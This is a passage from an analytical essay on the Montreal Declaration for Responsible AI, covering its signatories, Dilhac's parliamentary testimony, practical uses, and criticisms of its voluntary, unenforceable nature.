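Russell's approach also protects animals only indirectly, because the machine gives their welfare only as much weight as its users do. The Montreal Declaration protects all sentient beings directly. Anctil signed the 2022 declaration against animal exploitation, which suggests that he would also want to protect animals even when users did not care about their welfare.

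### "Robopolis" and the power of technology companies

Anctil returned to the subject of politics in his later lectures. The AI agents he discussed in the "Robopolis" talk listed by Obvia would make clause 9.2 harder to apply. If these agents act within seconds, people may often lack the time to make the final decision, and the exception in the English text could become the norm.

In his October 2025 lecture on technology billionaires, he called the sovereign state the most powerful machine human civilisation has created. According to Cégep Garneau's *Penser l'artifice* (2025), he drew on political philosophy, economics and speculative fiction to argue that the world is heading towards a cyberpunk future. He considered the television series *Alien: Earth* a fairly realistic picture of that future.

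This continues his 2019 complaint about billionaires, but the danger is more specific. In 2019 he wanted citizens to control technology through democratic decisions and law, and by 2025 he thought technology companies were threatening the states that make and enforce the law. The summary of the lecture does not include his earlier hope that AI might improve collective decisions, but it is too short to show that he had given up that hope.

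The drafters share some of Anctil's concern. They oppose monopolies and domination, and Dilhac told the parliamentary committee that companies must stop trying to write ethical principles and legislation in place of citizens, experts and parliaments. But the Declaration is not binding, and Dilhac presented it as a guide for later standards and laws. If Anctil is right that democratic states do not take the companies' power seriously, those laws may come too late or be too weak to restrain the companies.

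## How the Declaration was received and criticised

By November 2021, 2,369 citizens and 198 organisations had signed the Declaration, according to slides from inven-T, a Université de Montréal group that promotes responsible innovation. The Declaration's later, undated page, *The organizations and companies that signed the declaration*, lists 306 organisations. The true total may be slightly lower, because "Prologue AI" and "Prologue.AI" are listed separately.

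The Montréal Declaration prominently lists the City of Montreal, McGill University, the Université de Montréal's hospital centre (CHUM) and Quebec's financial regulator, the Autorité des marchés financiers, among its signatories. The Quebec Liberal Party, the construction company Pomerleau, the University of Waterloo and the province's professional order of land surveyors also signed.

Signing the Montréal Declaration for Responsible AI is a public promise that nobody enforces. The Declaration sets out no duties for signatories, such as publishing reports or accepting audits. A signatory that ignored the principles would risk little more than its reputation.

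### Dilhac's case to Parliament

In his testimony to the House of Commons ethics committee, published by openparliament.ca, Dilhac also said that AI could improve public services and correct injustices, but that the principles were urgent because society had to act before its digital infrastructure was fully in place and hard to change. He presented the Declaration as only a first step, a list of principles that AI developers "should commit to respecting".

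He compared it to the Declaration of Helsinki, a non-binding statement of ethics for medical research. But much of Helsinki's influence comes from ethics committees and journals that expect researchers to follow it, so a doctor who ignores it may be unable to run a study or publish the results. No comparable body could stop a company from selling an AI system that breached the Montreal principles. Dilhac told the committee that his team was trying to turn the principles into industrial standards and, through a consultation across Canada, into human rights for a digital society.

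### Later uses in policy and industry

The Declaration's activity report on its first four years (Montréal Declaration, 2022) covers efforts to promote the text and put it into practice, and priorities for the future. The team based the report on a consultation with the Declaration's authors, partners and signatory organisations, all of whom had some stake in the Declaration's success.

Antoine Congost gave a more critical account in June 2024, at an industry day that Obvia organised in Montreal. Congost works at IVADO, a Montreal AI research organisation, and had previously helped to promote the Declaration. *Action IA* (2024), a summary of the event, includes his examples of how organisations had used it:

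- **Finance:** Algora Lab, a laboratory to which Dilhac belongs, wrote recommendations on governing AI and protecting customers. AMF's *AI in the financial sector* confirms that the regulator commissioned the work.
- **Health:** CHUM made an online guide that helps entrepreneurs apply the principles to their projects.
- **AI design:** Obvia published a set of questions, which it calls a reflexivity grid, to help AI professionals and managers think through the ethical effects of a system.
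- **Internal rules:** Mila and Obvia included the Declaration in their own charters or drew on it.

Congost added that the Declaration's scientific team had contributed to standards at the OECD and UNESCO. Some later projects were for the public. In 2023 the Montreal Declaration announced a play on responsible AI, developed by the Montreal theatre company Duceppe and the playwright Dominique Leclerc.

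The reflexivity grid was still part of Obvia's policy work in October 2025. In a brief to the federal government, *Consultation gouvernementale sur les priorités nationales en matière d’intelligence artificielle*, Saba and Langlois (2025) presented it as a way to identify ethical issues at every stage of an AI system's life. Langlois heads Obvia and is one of the Declaration's 18 authors.

These examples show that the Declaration had practical uses, but most come from institutions close to the people who wrote it. The AMF's request for recommendations is the best evidence of wider influence, since a regulator can turn advice into requirements, but it does not show that any bank changed how it uses AI.

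### Whether signatories changed their conduct

Congost, who had worked to promote the Declaration and so had little reason to understate its success, said at the industry day that few signatory organisations reported any internal change. He said the Declaration's practical effect was limited or at least hard to assess. Most signatories still considered it relevant, but some found the principles too theoretical, and organisations often saw ethics as an obstacle to competitiveness.

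Bretel (2023), in *Rapport sur la mise en pratique de la notion de responsabilité*, tried to find out what signatories had done about the Declaration's principle of responsibility. Bretel, a doctoral student from France, spent three months at Mila in autumn 2023 with Dilhac as one of his supervisors. He contacted nearly 150 signatory organisations and interviewed about ten, including investment funds, software companies, artists and centres that help people in difficulty.

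Some people signed the Declaration after harassment, plagiarism or identity theft made them more concerned about ethics. Many signatories treated it as a general code of ethics, which helps explain why organisations with little connection to computing signed it. Signatories often used "responsibility" as another word for ethics.

A few organisations described specific practices. One wanted its software to show users how the model reasoned, so they could reach their own conclusions. Another had an ethicist supervise projects from design to sale. But its engineers delegated responsibility to the ethicist, which fits poorly with a principle meant to keep people responsible for their decisions.

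Bretel did not compare conduct before and after signing, and many of his interviewees described what organisations ought to do instead of what they had done. Those who agreed to an interview were probably more committed than those who did not reply. His study helps explain why organisations signed, but it can't show that signing changed them.

The clearest example of the Declaration's influence on a product is EmoScienS, a company founded in 2019 that makes software to read users' facial expressions at a screen. In *Action IA*, its co-founder Pierrich Plusquellec says the team used the Declaration's principles when designing the software. The company stores no images, and only users can see their own data. But Plusquellec was describing his own company, and privacy law might have led it to the same design, since legal experts had spent two years helping the team assess the risks to personal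 data.

### The objections the organisers recorded

Dilhac and Abrassart reported several objections they heard during the consultation, including that the Declaration was a rather futile exercise by academics. All 18 authors had academic or research posts, but the AMF and CHUM later used the work, so "futile" is too strong. Much of the objection still stands, however, for lack of evidence that the Declaration changed anyone's conduct.

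Others asked whether the world already had too many statements of AI ethics. At the 2024 industry day, Andréane Sabourin Laflamme, a philosophy teacher who co-founded a digital ethics laboratory, said that organisations had published several hundred charters, declarations and codes, with limited effect so far (*Action IA* includes her talk). Dilhac told MPs that the Declaration had a principle of solidarity that other documents lacked. This is a fair answer to the charge of repetition, but a distinctive principle can still be ineffective.

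The most serious of these objections was that writing rules for AI amounts to endorsing both AI and the idea that technology can organise society rationally. Dilhac and Abrassart took this seriously because past technologies had given people good reasons for distrust. They replied that criticism alone would not stop or redirect innovation, and asked critics to join the democratic debate about how to steer it.

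The Montreal Declaration endorses AI in general, calling it "a major form of scientific and technological progress" in its preamble. Rules do not have to endorse what they regulate. A law on pesticides, for example, can ban the worst ones. The two directors also underestimate what opponents can achieve. Public opposition can stop a particular use of AI even if it cannot stop AI research as a whole. In 2019, for example, San Francisco and Oakland banned their police from using facial recognition.

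### Ethics as a veneer

Martin (2021), in *L’éthique de l’intelligence artificielle, ou la misère de la philosophie 2.0*, turns this objection into a broader attack on AI ethics. Martin, who teaches at a Quebec college, argues that AI ethics makes the technology appear socially acceptable. In his view, ethicists accept AI first and propose limits afterwards, without asking whether society should develop it at all. He draws on the philosopher Cornelius Castoriadis, who held that ethics cannot replace politics. For Martin, ethics cannot make up for the faults of capitalism, and only a different economic system would allow people to control technology democratically.

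Martin argues that the Declaration's ethicists were not independent, because Dilhac worked closely with Bengio and later joined a federal advisory council on AI that Bengio chaired. He also argues that the principles came too late. Companies were already using facial recognition and connected home assistants to monitor people, and the oil company Suncor had announced that self-driving trucks would replace about 500 drivers' jobs over six years. Martin takes these examples from Olivier Schmouker, a business columnist who wrote about the Declaration the day after its launch.

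The second complaint is weaker. Laws against theft aren't pointless just because people break them. But a thief may go to court, so Martin's examples show the need for enforcement.

His worry about independence is more convincing, especially given Pineau's post at Facebook. The drafters needed people who understood the technology, but working closely with colleagues can make it harder to question their work.

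Martin writes that Tappolet, Maclure and Gibert, who all co-wrote the Declaration, belonged to a group of ethicists who helped Mila develop a contact-tracing app during the COVID-19 pandemic. The federal government turned the app down because Mila wanted to collect extensive health and demographic data as well as people's locations. Maclure later expressed doubts in the press about Mila's approach.

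Other evidence gives Martin some support. Congost said the Declaration helped signatories' reputations and made it easier to attract staff, funding and partners, but few signatories reported internal changes. Dilhac told MPs that deploying AI required trust, and that trust required public participation. Martin could reasonably call this a search for acceptability. But Dilhac also called participation a democratic requirement and said experts alone should not settle conflicts between values.

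The Declaration's principle of democratic participation partly answers Martin's criticism, because citizens with real control over AI could refuse a system as well as improve it. However, the principle does not specify who could make a company respect that refusal. The Declaration also does not discuss replacing capitalism, so anyone who shares Martin's politics will find the whole approach too narrow.

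### Two misleading contrasts

Critics in public law object instead that the Declaration draws too sharp a line between artificial and natural intelligence. Its preamble describes AI as able to do tasks "of which natural intelligence alone was thought capable", such as processing large amounts of information. But people have long done such work with filing systems, calculators and government departments, and today's AI systems depend on people to design them, label their data and act on their results.

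The distinction matters when something goes wrong. Suppose a welfare office uses an algorithm to assess claims and wrongly refuses a woman's benefits. The cause might be an old database error that a caseworker had no time to check. An accurate explanation of how the algorithm weighed her income would not reveal the error or the caseworker's lack of time.

This criticism is justified, because many clauses require the computer system itself to do something without naming the person who must make sure that it does. The drafters could fix this without changing the ten principles by giving separate duties to those who build databases, those who train front-line staff and those who audit decisions. They already give developers such a duty for testing.

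Critics also say the Declaration's focus on the future makes harm seem hypothetical, when algorithms already affect policing, immigration and welfare. The drafters wrote about the "development" of AI, and the workshops discussed imaginary cases set several years ahead. Critics add that the drafting team had no specialists in fields such as disability or race studies, who might have drawn attention to existing harm.

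Dilhac and Abrassart defend the method as a way to anticipate ethical disputes about new technologies. This fits Dilhac's warning to MPs that they should act before the infrastructure is in place, since it is easier to change a plan than a system that a whole city depends on. But the organisers could also have discussed existing systems, and people already harmed by an algorithm could have given first-hand evidence.

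The principles answer part of this criticism because they cover the use of AI as well as its development, so they apply to systems already in service. Critics have also suggested that the Declaration's opposition to domination based on "power, wealth, or knowledge" leaves room for hierarchies of race and gender. Clause 6.1 rules this out by forbidding AI systems to reproduce discrimination, including on ethnic and sexual grounds. However, the Declaration does not name any existing surveillance technology that governments should ban.

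A later project, HAND-AI, addressed one of the gaps in expertise. It aims to improve access to AI for people with disabilities. In December 2023 the Montréal Declaration announced $13,276 in funding for the project, a very small budget for such a large problem.

### A voluntary text

Catherine Régis, a law professor at Université de Montréal who helped write the Declaration, accepts that principles are not enough. In *How Ethical Frameworks Can Unleash the Full Power of AI*, an Innovating Canada article sponsored by the university, she said the framework "must evolve with binding norms" that set clear expectations and possible sanctions. She considers awareness of ethical issues a necessary first step, and sees the Declaration as general principles to guide an organisation's thinking, not as a ready-made tool or a set of rigid requirements.

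This flexibility probably helped the Declaration attract such varied signatories. Innovating Canada reports that many adapted the principles to their own needs and wanted more help applying them. But an organisation that adapts a principle can also make it easier to meet, and signatories face no penalty for treating "must" as a suggestion.

One of Bretel's interviewees said that ethics can take effect sooner than law, though with less force. The same person said that ethicists were regulating new technologies for longer and longer, because this was cheaper and more flexible for organisations. If so, voluntary ethics could give companies a reason to put off binding rules. Congost, who was more hopeful, thought the Declaration could prepare companies for future regulations, which would include many of the same ideas. But he also said incentives such as regulation and certification were still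 too rare.

Régis therefore gives the most realistic answer to this objection, and concedes its main point. No rewording could make a voluntary text enforceable. For example, clause 9.2 would become a right only if a legislature let people refused a loan by an algorithm demand a human decision, and penalised banks that did not comply.

People close to the project were still asking for stronger rules nearly seven years after the launch. In their October 2025 brief, Saba and Langlois urged the federal government to make AI-generated content traceable and to hold accountable those who produce and spread digital information.
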